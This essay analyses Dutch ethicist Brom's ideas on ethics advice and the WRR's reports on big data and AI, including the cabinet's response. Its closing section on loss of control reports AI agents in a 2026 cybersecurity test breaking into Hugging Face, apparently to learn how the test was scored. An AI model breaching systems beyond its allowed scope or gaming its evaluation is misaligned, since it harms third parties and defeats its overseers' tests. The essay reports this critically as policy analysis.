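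The evaluation supports Brom on the necessary limits of scientific advice. Subramaniam and colleagues observed that politicians who cannot or will not choose sometimes ask the WRR for advice instead. They recommended that the council make clear it does not exist to resolve political dilemmas. The evaluation also complicates Brom's picture of who gives advice, because natural scientists were the thinly represented group on the WRR's own council.

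### Brom's work since 2020

Brom's 2019 article was about disciplines and institutions, but he has more recently turned to what an individual ethicist should do. In *Ethicists in Animal Welfare Policy* (2025), he adapts a scheme by the American political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguished four roles for scientists: pure scientist, issue advocate, science arbiter and honest broker of policy alternatives (as listed in American Scientist's review of Pielke's book).

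Brom's "pure philosopher" develops theory without engaging directly in policy. The "ethics advocate" argues for a position derived from a particular theory, while the "ethics facilitator" clarifies what people disagree about. The "engaged philosopher" reframes a debate to open up more options. In the chicken dispute, an advocate might demand a ban for the sake of animal welfare, and a facilitator would set out what each side values. An engaged philosopher might ask whether the two sides could agree on farming standards instead of arguing about the rinse.

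All this depends on a public willing to listen to reasons. Brom worries that populism, which presents politics as a struggle between enemies, is destroying that willingness. His example is ritual slaughter, where ethicists risk having their work used in a divisive campaign. He faces the problem that Delvenne and Parotte took from Mouffe, that argument will not resolve some conflicts. His scheme in *A conceptual cartography* now makes room for this problem, because it sorts the four roles partly by whether an adviser sees democracy as deliberation or as contest.

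In *Orienting Public Policy*, a book published in August 2026, Brom (2026) treats deep moral disagreement as a normal condition of democracy and wants ethicists to make it more productive, without trying to end it. The opening chapter, *Ethics and public policy*, uses a WRR report on climate justice as an example of advice that clarifies moral assumptions without prescribing an outcome. Brom's *A roadmap for ethics advice for public policy* provides guiding questions for advisers who want to do the same. The questions start with the values and facts in an issue, then turn to possible common ground and options that opponents could at least tolerate.

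Brom has also become more sympathetic to philosophers who take sides. In 2019 he warned that individual political engagement could damage the humanities' reputation. In *The ethics advocate*, he now calls controversy an essential feature of advocacy, because moral progress depends on people questioning common morality. But he says advocates who want to influence society must take responsibility for the practical consequences of what they propose.

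In *Ethics facilitator*, Brom returns to the example of chlorine-washed chicken. He starts from the ethical matrix and adds the historical, legal, political and other contexts that it leaves out, which gives him a method of six questions. He describes this work as "interpretive rather than neutral". That is a candid position for the secretary of a council whose authority, according to Subramaniam and colleagues, depends largely on its reputation for neutrality. Brom's description is compatible with that reputation if neutrality means only that the council favours no party. But if politicians take it to mean that the advice contains no value judgements, Brom's account implies that they are mistaken, and an adviser who tells them so may lose some of the trust that leads them to read the advice.

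## The WRR reports on big data and AI, and Brom's part in them

The WRR's two main reports on digital technology both answer requests from the cabinet. The justice minister made the first request on 26 May 2014, asking for advice on big data, security and privacy. In the Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie's *Big data, veiligheid en privacy* (2014), the minister asked whether the law should focus less on access to data and more on its use, how the police could be open about profiling without making it useless, and how quantum computers would affect encryption.

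The council widened the scope of this request and replaced the minister's questions with five of its own. The minister had excluded the work of the intelligence services, but the WRR's *Big Data in een vrije en veilige samenleving* ("Big data in a free and ...") covers them alongside the police, prosecutors and fraud investigators. Ernst Hirsch Ballin, a law professor on the council, led the project group and Dennis Broeders coordinated it. The other members were Erik Schrijvers, Bart van der Sloot, Rosamunde van Brakel and Josta de Hoog.

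### The 2016 report on big data

The WRR divides the handling of big data into collection, analysis and use. Dutch and European law dealt mainly with collection. An organisation needed a specific purpose for gathering personal data and could gather only what that purpose required. With big data, an agency instead gathers whatever is available, or reuses data collected for another reason, and uses software to look for patterns. The analysis can turn harmless facts into sensitive information, for instance by assigning a probability of crime to everyone in a certain group. Rules about collection do not cover this new information, because it comes from the analysis.

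The council recommended keeping the existing limits on data collection and adding rules for analysis and use. It thought stricter limits on collection would destroy much of the benefit, but it would accept the existing limits only if the new rules were added.

One reason for the condition is that any profile flags some innocent people and misses some guilty ones. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 benefit claimants commit fraud, and that a profile flags 90% of them but only 5% of the honest claimants. It would flag 900 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people, so about 85% of the people under suspicion would be innocent.

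The WRR therefore wanted rules on acceptable margins of error. It also wanted the government to enforce the ban on automated decisions more strictly, including where an official formally decides but in practice always follows the computer's advice. Data analysis should not shift the burden of proof onto the citizen. Agencies would have a legal duty of care for the quality of their data and methods, and regulators would review their projects from outside. Large projects would run for three to five years, with an evaluation planned in advance. The council also wanted courts to hear more cases from civil rights organisations about systems that affect many people.

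The advice on profiling and proof looks good in hindsight. In *Mission AI*, the English version of the WRR's later AI report, Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers recall the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration used algorithms to look for fraudulent claims and wrongly accused thousands of parents, and the government eventually resigned over the affair.

Supervision was the weaker part of the plan. Someone had to check the analysis, but the WRR itself found that both the data protection authority and the intelligence watchdog lacked the powers, expertise and money to do so. A government that liked the lenient half of the advice could adopt it at once and take years to carry out the rest.

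Brom had little chance to influence the design of this project. The WRR's *Werkprogramma 2015* (2015) lists it among the topics the council chose at the end of 2014, and the minister wanted the advice by 1 July 2015. Brom started on 15 August. The report was late by then, and in a letter dated 6 November the minister told parliament to expect it at the end of the first quarter of 2016 (Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie, *Brief van de Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie*, 2015). Hirsch Ballin presented it on 28 April (WRR, 2016). Brom was in office for the project's last eight months, when the group was probably finishing its drafts. He may have commented on them, but the report names him only as secretary.

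### AI as a "system technology"

According to Blok (2021), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, the state secretary for economic affairs asked the WRR for advice on AI on 11 June 2018, on behalf of the cabinet. The WRR took more than three years to prepare its advice and spoke to over 170 outside experts, including Rinie van Est, Brom's former colleague at the Rathenau Instituut.

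The main claim of Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021), in *Opgave AI* ("Mission AI"), is that AI is a "system technology", like the steam engine, electricity and the internal combustion engine. Economists call such inventions general purpose technologies. They have three marks:

- **Pervasiveness.** People can use the technology in almost every part of the economy and society.
- **Continuing technical improvement.** It keeps getting better long after its first use.
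- **Complementary innovation.** It makes other inventions possible, as electricity did with household appliances.

The WRR infers from these characteristics that nobody can fully predict the effects of AI. Cars let people live farther from their work, and electrical appliances changed the position of women. Some predictions were wrong, such as the hope that cars would make cities clean by getting rid of horse manure.

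The WRR report argues against the popular approach of basing AI policy on lists of values. By the time it appeared, there were more than 300 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, many built around values such as privacy and transparency. The WRR considers these values important but thinks that no list can be complete, because AI affects whatever matters in the setting where it is used, such as a school or a court. The technology may also change the values themselves, as the car changed young people's ideas of freedom.

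The council instead proposes five long-term tasks, which it derives from how societies absorbed earlier system technologies. Each task has its own question and two recommendations.

| Task | Question | What the WRR recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Demystification | What are we talking about? | Make learning about AI an explicit aim of government; set up public registers of algorithms |
| Contextualisation | How will it work? | Choose the fields in which the Netherlands wants to develop AI; train and certify people who work with it |
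| Engagement | Who should be involved? | Help civil society organisations to deal with AI; make sure that developers hear from users and from the people affected |
| Regulation | What rules are needed? | Draw up a broad legislative agenda; act on surveillance, dependence on companies and concentrated power |
| Positioning | How does the country relate to others? | Practise "AI diplomacy", mainly within the EU; build defences against information warfare and the export of digital dictatorship |

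Contextualisation is the most practical of the five. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans also needs good data, suitable computers and doctors who know when to distrust the result. The WRR proposes a kind of AI licence for people who operate such systems or are responsible for their use, but not for everyone who encounters them.

Engagement is closest to the democratic side of technology assessment. Large companies and governments usually adopt a system technology first because they have the money and the motive. Civil society follows later, so the technology tends at first to widen existing differences in power. According to Prins and colleagues, digital rights groups already understood AI fairly well, but organisations for workers, patients, teachers and people in poverty often did not. The WRR wanted the government to support these organisations with subsidies and training.

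The WRR thought it too early for a separate AI ministry or a dedicated AI regulator. It proposed an AI coordination centre, where policy departments, regulators and the agencies that carry out policy would meet regularly and learn from each other. A ministerial subcouncil, a committee of ministers within the cabinet, would support the centre. The WRR considered this political link essential because officials can exchange information but need ministers to turn it into policy quickly.

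### The cabinet's response

The outgoing cabinet left the response to its successor, which replied on 7 October 2022. In the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), six members of the new cabinet accepted that AI is a system technology. They promised to make an algorithm register compulsory for public bodies, covering at least high-risk algorithms, and to set up an algorithm supervisor in 2023.

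The Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*, an appendix, goes through the recommendations one by one. The cabinet agreed with most of them and often listed work already under way in response. It was more reserved where the WRR had asked for something new and specific.

The WRR had wanted the Netherlands to choose the fields in which it would develop AI, because the government cannot help everywhere and important sectors might fall behind if it did not choose. The cabinet declined. It agreed with the WRR that AI affects many sectors, but for that reason preferred to support knowledge useful to several of them. The cabinet did name "human-centred AI" as a core value of the Dutch approach, but this describes how to develop AI and does not help an official choose between sectors such as farming and healthcare.

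The cabinet did not adopt the personal AI licence either. It pointed to the coming European AI Act, which would require competent people to supervise certain systems. It expected technical standards to define who counted as competent.

To coordinate AI policy, the cabinet offered a committee of senior officials from nearly all ministries, which had started work that summer. It also planned regular meetings about AI between ministries and more systematic contact with regulators. These measures cover much of what the coordination centre was meant to do, but they do not include the new committee of ministers. Instead, the officials would advise the cabinet's existing subcouncils.

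Some members of parliament wanted more than the response offered. A parliamentary committee discussed it with two members of the cabinet on 25 January 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). Two months later, Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga reminded the government that the WRR had found its AI policy inadequate and had called for a coordination centre (*Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga*, 2023).

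Progress was faster on the more concrete promises. The national algorithm register went online in December 2022, and the Dutch data protection authority opened a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms in January 2023. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. From February 2025 it required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. This requirement is close to the WRR's advice on training but does not involve a licence. By 2025, much of the regulation the WRR had asked for depended on the EU.

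### Brom's role in the AI report

Brom was secretary throughout the AI project, so there is no question about timing as there was in 2016. Still, the documents do not show that he took part in the writing. *Opgave AI* names six people who prepared and wrote it: Corien Prins, Haroon Sheikh, Erik Schrijvers, Eline de Jong, Monique Steijns and Mark Bovens. The preface also thanks former staff, interns and two colleagues who acted as sounding boards at the start. Brom is not among them, but is listed as secretary below the council members.

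Prins, as chair, and Brom, as secretary, signed the letter of 5 November 2021 that offered the report to the prime minister. In it they call AI the combustion engine of the 21st century and summarise the five tasks. Brom's signature may not be a personal endorsement, because signing such letters appears to be part of the secretary's job. Eight weeks earlier, he and Prins had signed a letter offering the prime minister a report on healthcare.

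Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers wrote the English version, which Springer published in 2023. Brom and Prins edit the series in which it appeared, Research for Policy, which aims to bring WRR studies to readers abroad. As a series editor, Brom therefore helped the report reach those readers, but he is not a co-author.

A reader who knows Brom's work may still recognise him in the report, which draws on history and recommends giving more people a say. One of its five tasks, contextualisation, differs from his "recontextualising" despite the similar name. Brom wants to put scientific advice back into the history and culture of an issue, while the WRR's task is to give AI the data, equipment and trained people it needs to work. The other similarities have simpler explanations than Brom's influence. Schrijvers wrote his doctoral thesis on the history of political representation outside parliament,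 and Sheikh wrote his on tradition and modernity. Brom may have encouraged these themes as secretary, but no published record shows that he did.

Brom has said little about AI in his own name. His clearest statement is in his 2019 article on the humanities, where he writes that "being human" is at risk. He expresses a serious concern there, but does not take a position on regulation or human-level AI. His television remark in 2012 was about internet search results, and he draws the examples in his recent papers on ethics advice from food and farming. Any account of his view of AI therefore has to be reconstructed from his general ideas about advice, and should be presented as a reconstruction.

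### Human-level AI and loss of control

The report's forecasts need separate treatment because its English version, published in 2023, does not update the 2021 text, according to a footnote. The most recent language model in its opening list of news stories is GPT-3, from 2020.

Sheikh and colleagues treat the idea that AI will soon equal humans as one of several myths about the technology. They argue that public contests give a false picture of progress. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the answer is nearly always the title of a Wikipedia page, but that did not make it good at medicine. Self-driving cars do well on a managed route but then fail to recognise a fallen traffic cone. They borrow an image from the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, that climbing taller and taller trees will never get anyone to the moon, and conclude that human-level AI is "still far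 beyond the reach of current methods".

The report's expectation that it would remain difficult for one system to do many kinds of work has aged badly. General-purpose models can now do this, unlike Watson and the Go program AlphaGo, which were each built for a single contest. By December 2026 these models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

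The authors did not rule it out, though. They said it would require further fundamental breakthroughs, and the new training methods of the following years were arguably such breakthroughs. They also sided with the computer scientist Stuart Russell against colleagues who laughed off the question. Russell compared those colleagues to people who build a train that will run off a cliff and say there is no need to worry because it will run out of fuel first. But a minister who read the chapter in 2021 would have thought there was plenty of time.

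The discussion of control is better. Sheikh and colleagues think the real danger is a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal very effectively, not one that comes to hate its makers or want power, as in films. They quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". Their example of the danger, from Russell, is an algorithm that selects social media posts to get as many clicks as possible. It made people's tastes more extreme instead of just showing them what they liked, because people with extreme views click more predictably.

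Something similar happened on a larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored. This supports the report's account of the mechanism, since the agents did not need to hate anyone, but it counts against the report's priorities. The report said that malign AI presupposed human-level AI, which it called a very distant prospect, and that talk of it could distract people from more serious threats. None of its ten recommendations is about testing or containing the most advanced systems. In its recommendation on demystification, it even advises officials to be critical of people who describe risky scenarios, which is sensible in general but could lead a ministry to ignore an accurate warning.

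The comparison with electricity is also limited because electricity has no goals and does not improve itself. People had to invent the appliances and redesign the factories, which gave governments decades to adapt. AI can already help invent products that complement it, and it does a growing share of AI research. If this makes AI improve much faster, the historical pattern from which the WRR took its five tasks may be a poor guide to how quickly governments must adapt.

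The best reply is that the WRR compares AI with electricity mainly to show that a technology of this kind spreads everywhere and has effects that nobody foresees. The WRR writes that it does not assume history will repeat itself, and its argument never relied on AI developing at the same speed as electricity. This point has held up well. A hospital with a far better model still has to fix its records and train its doctors, and patients still need somewhere to complain. Fast progress makes these tasks harder to finish in time.

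Fast progress also strengthens the case for the coordination centre. The WRR wanted ministers behind it so that the government could make policy quickly when it had to, but the cabinet left out this ministerial backing in 2022.
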